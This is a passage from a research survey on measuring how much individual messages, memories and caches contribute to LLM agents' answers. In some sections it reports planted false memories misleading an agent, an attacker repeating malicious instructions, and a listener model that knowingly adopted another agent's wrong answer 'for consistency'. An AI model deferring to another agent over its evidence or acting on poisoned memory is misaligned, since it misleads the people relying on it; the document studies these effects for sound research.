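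Yang and colleagues treat an effect near zero as inconclusive, and caution that it doesn't mean the memory is harmful. Their repair method, MeClear, uses leave-one-out only as a preliminary check. It then adds the memories one at a time in 16 random orders, averages how much each one changes the agent's performance, and flags those with an average below −0.05. Next it runs the agent with the most harmful memory hidden, then with the two most harmful hidden, and so on. It chooses the smallest set whose hiding brings the largest gain and makes the answer correct. The hidden memories stay in storage, because one that misleads the agent on this question may help with another.

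The paper also bounds the error from sampling only some of the orders. With 16 orders and five memories, the bound allows an error of 0.5, ten times the threshold for flagging a memory, so the evidence for the repair comes from the experiments. Yang and colleagues planted false memories in material from ten long conversations and counted how often each method restored the correct answer. With one false memory, leave-one-out succeeded in 87.2% of cases and MeClear in 89.6%. With two false memories, either of which was enough to cause the failure, leave-one-out succeeded in 6.3% and MeClear in 68.4%.

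Over all 745 cases, MeClear led by 25.5 percentage points. About 24 of those points come from the redundant cases, which made up 38% of the sample. If the sample had contained only single false memories, the lead would have been 2.4 points, so the overall lead depends as much on the mix of cases as on the method.

MeClear restored the correct answer more often than ProxySPEX, another method that allows for interactions between sources, but it picked out exactly the planted memories less often (47.0% of cases, against 54.2%). Its scores for individual memories are also rough. In one example, two paraphrases wrongly dated a trip to Italy to January 2023. MeClear removed both and restored the right answer, December, but scored these near-identical memories −0.094 and −0.219. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which decides which parts of a context to cut, also concludes that leave-one-out is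 reasonable on a small computing budget but less accurate than Shapley values.

### The case for giving duplicates nothing

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* proposes a score called RISE, which counts only what a source adds to all the others, so duplicates don't share credit. In its motivating example, a person asks the way to a café. A tells them to walk straight on for two blocks and turn left, B repeats this, and C gives a different route. The person turns left. An explanation that credits everyone would suggest that several independent sources agreed, when B only repeated A. According to the paper, a method that rewards repetition could also make an attacker's repeated malicious instruction look well supported.

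The score of source i is

RISE(i) = I(source i; answer | all other sources) / sum of the same quantity over all sources

where I is conditional mutual information, the amount by which source i reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the other sources. Mutual information describes a population of prompts, so strictly the score concerns a source's role across many episodes and not in one. Otherwise it closely resembles leave-one-out, because both measure what is lost when one source goes and the rest stay.

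Under the formula, exact duplicates both score zero, as the paper states. This conflicts with the café example, in which A is supposed to get the credit. B's words are enough to recover A's advice, and vice versa, so neither gets any credit.

The paper also claims that adding redundant context leaves the scores of the existing sources unchanged. The two statements can't both be true. Suppose message A gives the day of a delivery, equally likely to be Thursday or Friday, and message D gives the time, equally likely to be morning or afternoon. The answer must include both. Each message supplies one bit of information, so each has a RISE score of ½. An exact copy of A would be redundant, so according to the claim, adding it should leave both scores at ½. But A's information is now also available from the copy, so A and the copy both score 0, and D rises to 1 although D hasn't changed. The paper's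 appendix proves several other results but not this one. The claim fails when the added text repeats something important, though it does hold for text that has no bearing on the answer, such as a message about the driver.

The argument about attackers has the same problem. If an attacker writes a malicious instruction twice, both copies score zero and neither appears in the explanation. Shapley values divide a fixed total between interchangeable copies, so repeating the instruction earns no extra credit but doesn't hide it either.

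RISE does have a version for groups, which in the delivery example would give A and its copy a joint score of ½, but someone must find the copies first. Yuan and colleagues tried something similar by masking every copy that a program could find. With three models, this closed 78% of the gap between masking only the marked passage and masking every copy in their annotations. A simpler rule was to mask any region containing the key words or numbers. It reduced the number of surviving answers at least as much but covered three times the area. Masking that much more makes it harder to say why an answer changed.

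The RISE paper's experiments give the method little support. One test used 20 reading questions with repeated or reworded context and measured how much each method split credit among duplicates, where a lower score is better. Attention weights scored 0.29, RISE 0.50 and a removal-based method 0.73. RISE's rankings were also the least stable when the prompt changed, with a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.68 for attention and 0.81 for removal. Another table in the paper reports much better results for RISE, between 0.06 and 0.10 for splitting and around 0.7 for stability, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

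A further test used 30 prompts with overlapping passages on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. RISE and ordinary leave-one-out produced results identical to the last digit, including the margins of error, and both did much better than attention. The test therefore shows no advantage for RISE, and the paper is more convincing as a defence of the zeros that leave-one-out gives to duplicates. A duplicate should score zero if the score measures what it added to everything else, though zero would be the wrong score for tracing where the fact came from.

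### Giving the listener one source alone

Another kind of run, in which the listener gets only one source, can help show where the fact came from. In the four-speaker model, the holder's message alone produces the right answer at every r, and so does the message of anyone else who has the fact.

This test can also distinguish cases that leave-one-out effects and Shapley values cannot. Suppose three messages all say Thursday. One listener needs only one message to answer, while another answers only if at least two messages agree. Removing one of the three messages changes neither listener's answer, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. Every Shapley value is ⅓ for both listeners, because the messages are interchangeable. But when each listener gets a single message, only the first listener answers.

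Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, applied this idea to ten models that read both text and images. They gave each model two inputs together, then each input alone, and checked which inputs reproduced the joint answer by themselves. If both did, either input was enough, and if neither did, the model needed both. With two inputs, running one alone is the same as removing the other, so the single-source test takes no extra runs, but with three or more inputs it does.

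| Task | The two inputs | Only one reproduced the answer | Either sufficed | Model needed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | Plot summary, poster | 42.4% | 19.6% | 38.0% |
| Parity of a function | The same function as text and as an image | 18.8% | 80.9% | 0.2% |
| Maximum flow through a network | The same network as text and as an image | 34.5% | 54.6% | 10.9% |
| Driving questions | Two halves of a set of six camera views | 35.9% | 59.3% | 4.9% |

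The two mathematical tasks each present the same problem twice, so in principle the inputs overlap completely. Yet on the network problems, either input alone was enough in only 54.6% of cases, and on one of these tasks, adding the text to the image changed up to 82% of one model's answers. Two sources can contain the same information while a particular model can read only one of them well, so an experimenter who sets r by comparing the texts may get the overlap wrong for the model being tested.

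The driving questions have the opposite problem. Javadov and colleagues made sure that only one half of the camera views contained the evidence, but either half alone reproduced the answer in 59.3% of cases. The evidence did matter, since the models were a median of 27.9 percentage points more accurate with the half that contained it. But a model can guess the same answer without the evidence, and the rule checks only whether answers match. A run with neither half would expose many of these guesses. The percentages for this task are also rough, because it had only 55 questions.

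The result also depends on how strictly one compares the answers. On the film task, when two answers matched only if they listed exactly the same genres, restoring a missing input changed 70.1% of answers in the median setting. Counting lists with a 75% overlap as the same lowered the figure to 62.9%. Asking the models could not replace running the test, because their statements implied that they needed both inputs in 14.3% of film cases, compared with 38.0% in the actual runs.

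### When repetition does add something

The four-speaker model assumes that once the listener has the fact, another copy makes no difference. This is reasonable if the listener only has to look up a day. It may fail if the messages are unreliable and the listener has to judge how likely they are to be true, because three messages may persuade it when one would not.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured how much weight models give to repeated evidence. Each model read six reports on whether a hidden state was 0 or 1, then estimated the probability that it was 1. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. Three reports came from one origin and three from another. The prompt explained how strongly the errors of reports from the same origin were related, so Shao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability and compare the model's answer with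 it.

One unit of weight is the change in log-odds from one independent report. Three agreeing reports from one origin have a weight of 3 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always share the same error. Between these extremes, each further report from the same origin adds weight, but less than the one before it. The exact leave-one-out effect of any one of the three is the weight that a third report adds to the other two.

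| Correlation between reports from one origin | Exact weight of three agreeing reports | Exact leave-one-out effect of each | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3.908 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 0.176 | 2.640 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 0.031 | 2.177 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.914 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the three leave-one-out effects add up to about 0.53, less than a third of what the reports contribute together. Removing the reports one at a time therefore misses most of their combined contribution, even when they overlap only partly.

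*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) covers a related case, duplicate attempts at a reasoning problem, where each extra copy adds less value than the last. If one attempt is worth log 2 and three are worth log 4, each of the three has a leave-one-out effect of log(4/3), or 0.29, and a Shapley value of 0.46. Leave-one-out still gives the duplicates too little credit, but more than zero.

Only some models came close to the exact weights, which are those of an ideal reasoner. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers within 0.001 of the exact probability in nearly all of the 2,976 cases, so for them a fully dependent report added nothing. Claude Haiku 5.5, with thinking turned off, gave three such reports a weight of 2.914, almost as if they were independent. Qwen2.5-32B gave them 3.377 and Gemma 3 27B gave them 5.512, with a slightly different prompt. Starting from even odds, a weight of 1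 raises the probability to 65%, and a weight of 2.914 raises it to 86%.

The two versions of the leave-one-out test can therefore give different results for copies when the listener is like Haiku. Suppose Haiku's weight of 2.914 is spread evenly over three copies and there is no other evidence. Removing one copy lowers the probability from 86% to 77%, so an experimenter who measures probabilities finds that each copy has a positive effect, while one who only checks whether the more probable answer changes finds an effect of zero. With Opus or Sol as the listener, both versions give zero.

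The prompt matters as well as the model. Shao and colleagues also told the models to count only the earliest report from each origin. When the reports were fully dependent, this instruction cut Haiku's mean squared error from 0.0312 to 0.0010, bringing Haiku close to the listener that the four-speaker model assumes. When the reports were independent, it raised the error of Opus and Sol from almost zero to 0.044, because they followed it and ignored four reports that contained real evidence.

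## Messages that tell the listener what it already has

A message can also repeat something the listener already has, such as a fact in a document it was given or one it learned in training. Deleting the message may then not change the listener's answer, as when two messages repeat each other. An experimenter can find out how much the overlap matters by running the same test without the listener's own evidence.

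### The value of a message with and without evidence

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, ran this experiment with one speaker and one listener. The speaker, usually GPT-4o mini, answers a question and passes on its reasoning and answer. The listener then answers the same question under four conditions, with or without its own evidence and with either the message or a placeholder such as "N/A". The evidence is usually the paragraphs that contain the necessary facts, but for tasks that ask for a database query, it is a description of the database.

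The value of the message is

τ = score with the message − score without the message

which is its leave-one-out effect on the score, averaged over questions. Gamma compares this value between the two evidence conditions:

Γ = τ(no evidence) − τ(with evidence)

If gamma is positive, the message is worth less to a listener that has its own evidence. For example, when GPT-4o mini was also the listener on HotpotQA, the message raised the listener's score from 33.1% to 67.4% without evidence but lowered it from 72.9% to 67.2% with evidence. Gamma is therefore 34.3 − (−5.7) = 40.0 points.

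The main results cover five listeners and four benchmarks. BIRD requires writing database queries, and the other three require answering questions using facts from several documents. Each cell below gives the value of the message in percentage points, first without evidence and then with it.

| Listener | BIRD | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +26.7, +1.3 | +37.9, +7.7 | +46.6, +21.8 | +34.3, −5.7 |
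| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +27.3, −4.0 | +38.3, +10.5 | +43.2, +16.8 | +32.8, −5.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +16.7, −12.0 | +17.4, −10.2 | +15.6, −7.1 | +30.4, −5.8 |
| GLM-5 | +14.0, −12.7 | +14.6, −5.9 | +10.9, −7.8 | +13.6, −3.4 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | +27.3, −4.7 | +16.3, −5.4 | +12.8, −6.1 | +20.0, −6.3 |

Gamma is positive in all 20 combinations, ranging from 16.9 to 40.0 points, and no 95% interval extends below 10.4. A fifth benchmark, DROP, which tests reading comprehension, adds five more values, between 48.6 and 69.2.

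Gong and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a listener without evidence can often barely answer, so a message can help it a lot. A listener that already scores 90% can gain at most ten percentage points. The positive gammas therefore confirm that overlap shrinks the effect of removing a message, but they don't show how much the message influences the listener's answer relative to its evidence.

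In 15 of the 20 combinations, the value in the table is negative, meaning that listeners with evidence did worse when they saw the message. In 13 of these, the interval excludes zero. If a message only repeated what the listener already had, removing it would make no difference.

Whether the message helps also depends on the listener. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the same messages raised GPT-4o mini's score by 21.8 points and lowered GLM-5's by 7.8, though both had the same evidence. Without the message, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 67 of the 120 questions from that evidence and GLM-5 correctly answered 100, so the overlap again depended partly on how well each model could read its documents.

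### Right answers that a message turns wrong

Over all 25 combinations, the average value of a message to a listener with evidence is −0.6 points, with an interval from −4.1 to 3.3. This average is close to zero, but the messages changed many individual answers. In the 20 combinations of the table, listeners with evidence gave 2,184 correct answers without the message, and 274 of these (12.5%) became wrong with it. Of the 966 answers that were wrong without the message, 202 became right. The message thus changed whether the answer was correct in 15% of cases, and the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

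The share of right answers that turned wrong ranged from 1 in 67 for GPT-4o mini on 2WikiMultihopQA to 24 in 75 (32%) for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD.

Chance explains little of this. An answer counted as correct without the message only if the listener got it right in at least two of three runs. Gong and colleagues also ran a control on HotpotQA questions that the listener could answer alone but the speaker had got wrong. When GPT-4o mini answered again without the message, 1 of its 64 answers became wrong, compared with 17 when it saw the message. The numbers were 1 and 10 of 64 for DeepSeek, and 0 and 3 of 70 for Kimi, which is too few to draw a conclusion about that model. Neither presenting the message as the output of an unverified tool nor instructing the listener to give the evidence precedence made a detectable difference.

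The listeners mostly copied the speaker's mistake. In 77 of 82 cases that Gong and colleagues checked, the new wrong answer was the one in the message. One question asked which of two directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, was from the US. DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that Richter was born in Connecticut and that the other agent "oddly picks Wayne Wang", but then chose Wang "for consistency".

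A removal test works well in such cases. Without the message, the listener answers "Richter", so the test correctly traces the error to the speaker. If the speaker had also written "Richter", removing its message would probably have changed nothing. So when the listener has good evidence, the test can detect a message that overrides it but will usually miss one that agrees with it.

### What the 20 positive results repeat

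Gong and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling their questions 10,000 times and recomputing the result each time. This covers repetition across episodes, but not across seeds, models or levels of overlap. The intervals also include some variation between runs, which should be small because the models ran at temperature 0.

Each interval is calculated for one fixed model, so it doesn't apply to other listeners. The evidence about models comes from comparing the five listeners. Gamma has the same sign for all five, but whether a message helps a listener with evidence varies among them. The 20 results are not independent, because every listener answered the same 630 questions and read messages from the same speaker. Three other speakers, tested on two benchmarks, gave gammas between 20 and 43 points, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o mini's messages.

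The main experiment has only two levels of overlap. The listener gets either no evidence or evidence the experimenters know is right. A search system often retrieves something in between, and two levels aren't enough to show how quickly a message loses value as the evidence improves.

### Relayed caches and the mismatched-content control

In some systems, one agent (the speaker) communicates with another (the listener) by passing on its *key-value cache*, the intermediate results its model stored for each token, instead of text. The developers of these systems credit the resulting gains to the "latent thoughts" in the cache. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tests this claim, mainly on LatentMAS, which places the speaker's cache in front of the listener's own.

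Deleting the cache can't settle the question, because a listener might benefit from receiving any cache, whatever it is about. Cheng and colleagues therefore used a *mismatched-content control*. They took a batch of 20 questions and gave each listener the cache that the speaker had produced for a different question in the batch. The caches are the same ones as before, equally well formed, and only their pairing with the questions has changed. If accuracy falls, the listener must have depended on content specific to its own question. The effect of removing the cache then splits into two parts:

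right cache − no cache = (right cache − mismatched cache) + (mismatched cache − no cache)

The first part is the value of getting the right cache, and the second is the value of getting any cache of that kind.

Cheng and colleagues created questions that the listener couldn't answer alone. They showed the speaker four pairs of random made-up names and words, then asked the listener which name went with a given word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly under each of three sampling seeds. With a cache from a speaker that had seen irrelevant pairs, it scored 23% to 25%, about the same as guessing among four options. It scored only about 11% with a mismatched cache because it often gave the right answer to the other question, which clearly shows that the listener was reading the cache.

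The benchmark questions in this table are ones the listener can often answer alone. The scores are percentages averaged over five seeds.

| Listener and task | Right cache | Mismatched cache | Cache set to zeros | No cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical exam questions (MedQA) | 75.2 | 74.8 | 60.5 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 88.3 | 88.1 | 95.8 | 95.6 |

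On the medical questions, removing the cache would lower the score by 11.0 points, but replacing it with a cache from another question preserves 10.6 of those points. Some of the benefit comes from formatting, since the scoring program couldn't read 554 of 2,500 answers without a cache, compared with 34 with the right one. On the science questions, the smaller model would have done better with no cache. In both cases, removal correctly measures the effect of having a cache, but it would be wrong to attribute that effect to the speaker's thoughts about the question.

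When the listener needed the speaker's information, the right cache scored 61 to 91 points higher than a mismatched one. This held for five models from three families: Qwen3 in three sizes, Mistral-Nemo-12B and phi-4. When the listener could attempt the question alone, the difference was between −1.1 and +1.5 points, though Cheng and colleagues didn't test phi-4 in this setting. For the Qwen3 models, they could rule out a difference of more than 2.8 points on every task. That figure is the average gain over text communication reported in the LatentMAS paper. For Mistral-Nemo, they found no advantage but couldn't rule out one of that size.

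The needed and unneeded caches were also compared on different tasks. To address this, Cheng and colleagues returned to the made-up names and gave Qwen3-8B the four pairs as visible text as well as the cache. The model then answered every question correctly whether the cache was right, irrelevant or mismatched, so the right cache's 89-point advantage over a mismatched one fell to zero on the same questions. A perfect score leaves no room for a cache to help, so Cheng and colleagues say this supports their explanation without establishing it. A mismatched cache could still have done harm, as Gong and colleagues' wrong messages did, but it never did in 1,500 answers, perhaps because pairs of other random words don't contradict the text.

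A message can have a small effect even when the listener needs its content, because the content may not get through. Cheng and colleagues tested two other systems on the made-up names. With KVComm, which passes on only some layers of the cache, the right cache beat a mismatched one by 7 to 11 points. With C2C, which translates the cache for a different model, the difference was between −1.8 and +2.0 points, so they detected no transfer of the speaker's information even though the listener needed it. An experimenter who finds no effect should therefore check that the message's content can reach the listener, using questions that require the message.

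The seeds in this audit change only how the listener samples its answers, while the questions, caches and mismatched pairings stay fixed. The main intervals therefore cover variation across sampling seeds but not episodes, whereas Gong and colleagues' intervals cover episodes but not seeds. Both kinds of variation matter. On the benchmarks, the sign of the difference between right and mismatched caches changed from seed to seed in seven of nine model-task combinations. When Cheng and colleagues also resampled the questions, the intervals for the Qwen3 models still stayed within 2.8 points.

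Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested the same system with fewer questions and seeds. On GSM8K, giving Qwen3-4B the speaker's cache lowered its accuracy by only 1.0 point. This combined a loss of 6.2 points from receiving any cache at all with a gain of 5.2 from receiving the right one. With Qwen3-8B, receiving any cache raised accuracy and receiving the right one lowered it. Cheng and colleagues, with 500 questions per seed, found that the right cache added 1.5 points for the smaller model and nothing for the larger. Zhang and Emu used 100 and 60 questions, so the reversal they found between models may be due to chance.

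Other papers use similar controls. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) treats swapping in another example's message as a necessary test of content, and *LatBridge* (2026) also notes that a fully mismatched message and no message can give different results.

### Not needed, but perhaps used

A listener may be sensitive to what a message says even when it would have given the same answer without the message. Gong and colleagues provide evidence of this from 100 HotpotQA questions that the speaker had answered correctly. When the listener, GPT-4o mini, had its own evidence, removing the speaker's message lowered its score from 96.0% to 90.8%. When another model rewrote the message to argue for a wrong answer, the score fell to 57.0%. The listener may respond differently to a message that agrees with its evidence than to one that contradicts it, so the fall to 57.0%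 doesn't show how much the original messages contributed.

The question is harder when a passage overlaps with the listener's memory, because the experimenter can remove the passage but not what the listener learned in training. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) instead trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer comes from the context or from memory.

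Each training example was a Wikipedia passage and an incomplete sentence about it, which the model had to finish with a name. If the model already knew the name, Brink and colleagues removed it from the passage, so that the answer had to come from memory. Otherwise they left it in, so that the answer had to come from the passage. On new examples of this kind, a linear probe reached F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.92 (1 is perfect) for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

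On questions the model could answer from either the passage or its memory alone, the probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage.

A removal test would give nearly the opposite result. Brink and colleagues chose facts that the model could produce without the passage, so deleting the passage should leave the answer the same, apart from chance and differences in the prompt, and its leave-one-out effect would be zero in almost every case. The probability version of the test might show a small effect if the passage made the model more confident. Both results can be true, because a model may take its answer from a passage even when it could have answered without it.

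It is less clear how far the 87.1% can be trusted. Brink and colleagues built every training example so that only one source could supply the answer, either by removing the name or by choosing one the model didn't know. The probe was therefore not trained on the cases that matter here, where both sources are available, and there is no independent record of which source the model used in them. The probe also has only two labels, so it must assign the answer to either the passage or the model's memory, even if the model combined them.

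The probe may also be responding to the answer's words appearing in the passage. Brink and colleagues tested this by placing the correct answer in an unrelated passage. On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 0.977 on ordinary passages from the same dataset to 0.724, and a more complex probe's fell to 0.541, close to guessing. When both sources are sufficient, the answer's words are always in the passage, so this weakness could inflate the 87.1%. However, the probe does not attribute every answer to context just because there is a passage. When the model knew the fact and the passage was irrelevant, the probe attributed 92% of answers to memory.

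The probe is also less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. Its F1 score was only 0.37 for Mistral-7B and 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B on facts about companies and their products, which were almost absent from the training data. Each model needs its own probe and may need a new one after retraining.

Even if a probe accurately predicts which source a model follows, the internal signal it reads may play no part in the choice, as *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out. The paper tests for this by swapping activation values between prompts in which the context carries high and low authority, and checking whether the model's choice of source changes. Until a probe passes such a test in cases where both sources agree, its result is a reason to doubt that the model ignored a passage with zero effect, but not proof that the model used it.

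## Wrong messages that helped, and how many runs it took to show it

Gong and colleagues found that listeners often copy a speaker's mistake. But a message with a wrong answer can also help, for instance if it contains the right formula and an arithmetic slip. Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, looked for such messages by removing one at a time from a pool of five. (They are a different team from the one behind MeClear.) They wanted to estimate

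value of message i = P(right answer | all five messages) − P(right answer | all except message i)

which is the message's leave-one-out effect on the listener's chance of being right. It applies to one listener reading one particular pool. Because it is a difference between two probabilities, estimating it takes many runs with the message and many without.

### Why one removal proves little

Suppose the listener is right 70% of the time with a message and 50% of the time without it, and an experimenter runs the listener once with the message and once without. The table compares this case with a message that has no effect, where the listener is right 70% of the time either way.

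| Result of one pair of runs | Message adds 20 points | Message does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the message, wrong without | 35% | 21% |
| Wrong with the message, right without | 15% | 21% |
| No change | 50% | 58% |

The pair shows no change half the time even when the message helps. If the message does nothing, the pair still shows a change 42% of the time, which is the noise floor from the delivery example. Seeing the answer go wrong without the message is therefore weak evidence that the message helps. It raises the probability from 50% to only 62.5% for an experimenter who initially considers both cases equally likely.

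The number of runs needed follows from a standard formula. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p and q, at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

runs in each condition.

| Right with the message | Right without it | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 12 |
| 70% | 50% | 90 |
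| 70% | 60% | 350 |
| 70% | 65% | 1,370 |

An effect half as large takes roughly four times as many runs to detect. The experimenter could instead use 90 pairs of runs to test 90 different messages, one pair each. That would give a rough estimate of their average effect, but almost no information about any one of them.

Averages over many episodes are noisy too. In *CausalOdyssey*, Chen (2026) built a team of four agents that suggests diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. One agent ranks the candidate diseases and the other three only comment afterwards, so removing any of those three can't change the ranking. But when Chen removed them one at a time and reran the system on 624 patients, the share with the right disease ranked first moved by up to 2.4 percentage points, because the ranking agent's output varied by chance between runs. In one comparison, the top-ranked disease went from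 right to wrong or the reverse for 57 patients. A reader who didn't know how the system was built might have concluded that one of the commenting agents was making the rankings worse.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks and found noise of similar size. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculated that, with typical noise, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

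### Replaying 1,000 pools of messages

Yang and colleagues tested two families of open-weight models, using Gemma 4 31B from Google and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI. For each problem, one call to the model assigned five roles, then five speakers each wrote a message without seeing the others' work. Each speaker had to state an answer before describing its reasoning. A listener from the same family read the problem and the messages, with a warning that some might be wrong, and worked out its own answer. gpt-oss-120b graded the answers for both families.

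The experimenters stored the messages so that the listener would read the same texts every time. They tested each family on 1,000 problems, 200 from each of five benchmarks in mathematics and science. For every problem they ran five *replay blocks*, each with two calls on the full pool and one call per message with that message removed. A message's effect in a block is the average of the two full-pool results minus the result without that message. This takes 35 listener calls per problem, or 35,000 per family.

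Comparing the two full-pool calls measures the noise floor directly. One was right and the other wrong in 2.1% of blocks for Gemma and 7.3% for gpt-oss. The listener ran at temperature 0, but differences in how the computation is batched and rounded can still change the output.

These averages understate the noise on the problems that are sometimes answered correctly and sometimes not, where removal effects mainly show up, because they also include many problems that the listener always gets right or always gets wrong. If the listener gets a problem right a third of the time, two identical calls disagree 44% of the time.

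Five blocks also give little evidence about a single message. For the message that raises accuracy from 50% to 70%, the effect estimated from ten calls with it and five without has a standard error of about 27 points, which is larger than the effect. Yang and colleagues called a message helpful if the 95% bootstrap interval for its average effect lay above zero. In the usual version of the bootstrap, a message qualifies if accuracy is higher with it in three blocks and the same in the other two. If the listener is right half the time whatever it reads, at least 6.5% of messages will qualify by chance.

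To find out how many labels chance would produce, they shuffled the seven results within each block and applied the same rule. For Gemma, 73 messages with wrong answers received the label in the original results, about 48 more than expected from shuffling.

Some of the 73 answers might have been right but misgraded. Two authors checked 25 of them without knowing the automatic grades. Both judged 22 wrong, and they disagreed on the other three. A separate automatic check found that six of the 73 messages reached the correct answer later in their reasoning, but excluding them made little difference to the overall count. The grades for the listener's answers are less certain. In an audit sample, only 76% of the "helpful" labels stayed the same when the same model graded again, and 66% when two other models did.

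### Testing the selected messages again

Yang and colleagues then tested each of the 73 messages with 20 new blocks, fixing the analysis in advance and randomising the order of the calls. They confirmed the effect for 34 of the messages, using a rule meant to keep false confirmations to about 10% of the total.

As a check, Yang and colleagues ran the same test on 39 messages that had shown no effect in the first replay, and two passed. At that rate, about four of the 73 would pass by chance. They estimated an upper bound of between 11.4 and 20.8 expected false confirmations, allowing for the small number of controls and different ways of scoring them. So 34 is more than chance should produce, but the comparison can't identify which of the 34 are real.

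The other 39 messages may still have helped. The test had only a 22% chance of confirming a message worth 30 points, but an 87% chance of confirming one worth 50. If all 73 messages had been worth 30 points each, the test would have confirmed only about 16.

The new effects were on average only 0.35 times as large as the first estimates. This is probably mainly because the experimenters had chosen the messages for their large first estimates. Under the usual bootstrap rule, a message needs an estimated effect of at least 30 points over five blocks to get the label. A message whose true effect is 20 points can therefore be selected only when chance has exaggerated its effect. Chance has no tendency to exaggerate the effect again in new runs, so the estimate falls.

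van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that this happens in general when estimates have normally distributed errors. If researchers keep only the significant results, those results overstate the size of the effects on average. The exaggeration depends only on the ratio of the true effect to its standard error, and it is worst in studies with little power. According to their formula, an effect twice its standard error comes out 1.4 times too large, and one equal to its standard error 2.5 times too large. For the 20-point effect with a standard error of 27 points, the factor is about 3.2, so a repeat should find about 0.3 of the first estimate.

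That figure is close to 0.35 partly by coincidence, since the 73 messages had different true effects, some of them probably zero, and weren't selected by the rule in the formula. But the match does show that a drop of this size needs no special explanation. A study that reported only the first replay would have overstated the effects nearly threefold.

Researchers can shrink the first estimate without doing new runs. If the true effects are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, and the estimate has standard error e, van Zwet and Cator show that multiplying it by s²/(s² + e²) removes the bias. If s is 20 points and e is 27, the factor is 0.35. Unlike new runs on the selected messages, this method requires knowing s and assuming a normal distribution, which fits badly when most messages have no effect and a few have a large one.

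### Five wrong answers to a rolling problem

In one episode, one wrong message helped and another did harm. The problem, from a materials science benchmark, is to find how much thinner a metal slab can become in one pass between two rollers, given that the rollers are 450 mm in diameter and grip the slab at an angle of 10°. The benchmark accepts answers from 6.60 to 7.40 mm. The five speakers proposed 3.45, 17.45, 1.73, 11.03 and 39.67 mm, all wrong.

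The message with the answer 1.73 mm (A) also contains a formula, the radius times the squared tangent of the angle. For a radius of 225 mm, the formula gives 7.00 mm, which is acceptable, but the message doesn't include that calculation. The message with the answer 39.67 mm (B) includes 3.42 as another possible result before giving 39.67 as the final answer.

| Messages given to the listener | Right in the first replay | Right in the new runs |
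|---|---|---|
| All five | 5 of 10 | 13 of 40 |
| All except A | 0 of 5 | 0 of 20 |
| All except B | 5 of 5 | 19 of 20 |

In the new runs, A raised the listener's success rate by 32.5 points, down from 50 in the first replay. B lowered it by 62.5 points, slightly more than before. A single pair of runs would have shown A's benefit only about a third of the time, because the listener was usually wrong even with all five messages.

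In the first replay, the listener's right answers were all 7.00 and its wrong ones were 3.42 or 39.67. This suggests that A's formula helped and B's numbers misled the listener. But the runs removed whole messages, so they don't show which part of A mattered. Yang and colleagues also chose this episode afterwards because it had large effects in both directions, and it was the only one that met their conditions. It therefore shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur.

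The speakers had to give an answer before their reasoning, which may explain how a message can contain a good formula and a bad answer. In a separate experiment on problems that Gemma could solve alone, 52.0% of the proposed answers were wrong when the answer came first, compared with 32.5% when the reasoning came first. Useful wrong messages may therefore be rarer in systems that let speakers reason first, but Yang and colleagues did not replay the new messages to test this.

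### What did not carry over

On Omni-MATH-2, a set of competition mathematics problems, 8 of 42 messages passed the new test, compared with 26 of 31 on the other four benchmarks. The server running the model for Omni-MATH-2 had changed between the two rounds, so the difference may come from the problems, the server or both. The evidence that individual messages help also depends heavily on SciBench, a set of college science problems. Without it, only 19 messages passed, fewer than the conservative bound of 22.7 on false confirmations.

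About 71% of the original excess of 48 helpful labels was also common to the whole pool rather than specific to individual messages. Suppose the listener is right 90% of the time with all five messages and 40% of the time with any four. Every message then has a value of 50 points, but none contributes more than the others. To separate this shared effect from differences between messages, Yang and colleagues kept the full-pool results unchanged and shuffled only the five removal results within each block. The shuffled results still produced about 59 helpful labels, leaving an excess of 14 that reflects differences between messages in the same pool. A change in the server during a block could have contributed to the shared effect, because the first replay always made its calls in the same order.

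The excess of 14 came largely from Omni-MATH-2. Without that benchmark, it fell to 3.9, with an interval that includes zero. But the new test confirmed the fewest messages on Omni-MATH-2, so the two main pieces of evidence about individual messages depend on different benchmarks, and neither shows an effect across all five. The best evidence that messages within a pool differ comes from 17 problems where the new runs included both a selected message and one from the same pool that had shown no effect. The selected messages had an effect 40 points larger on average, with an interval from 19 to 61.

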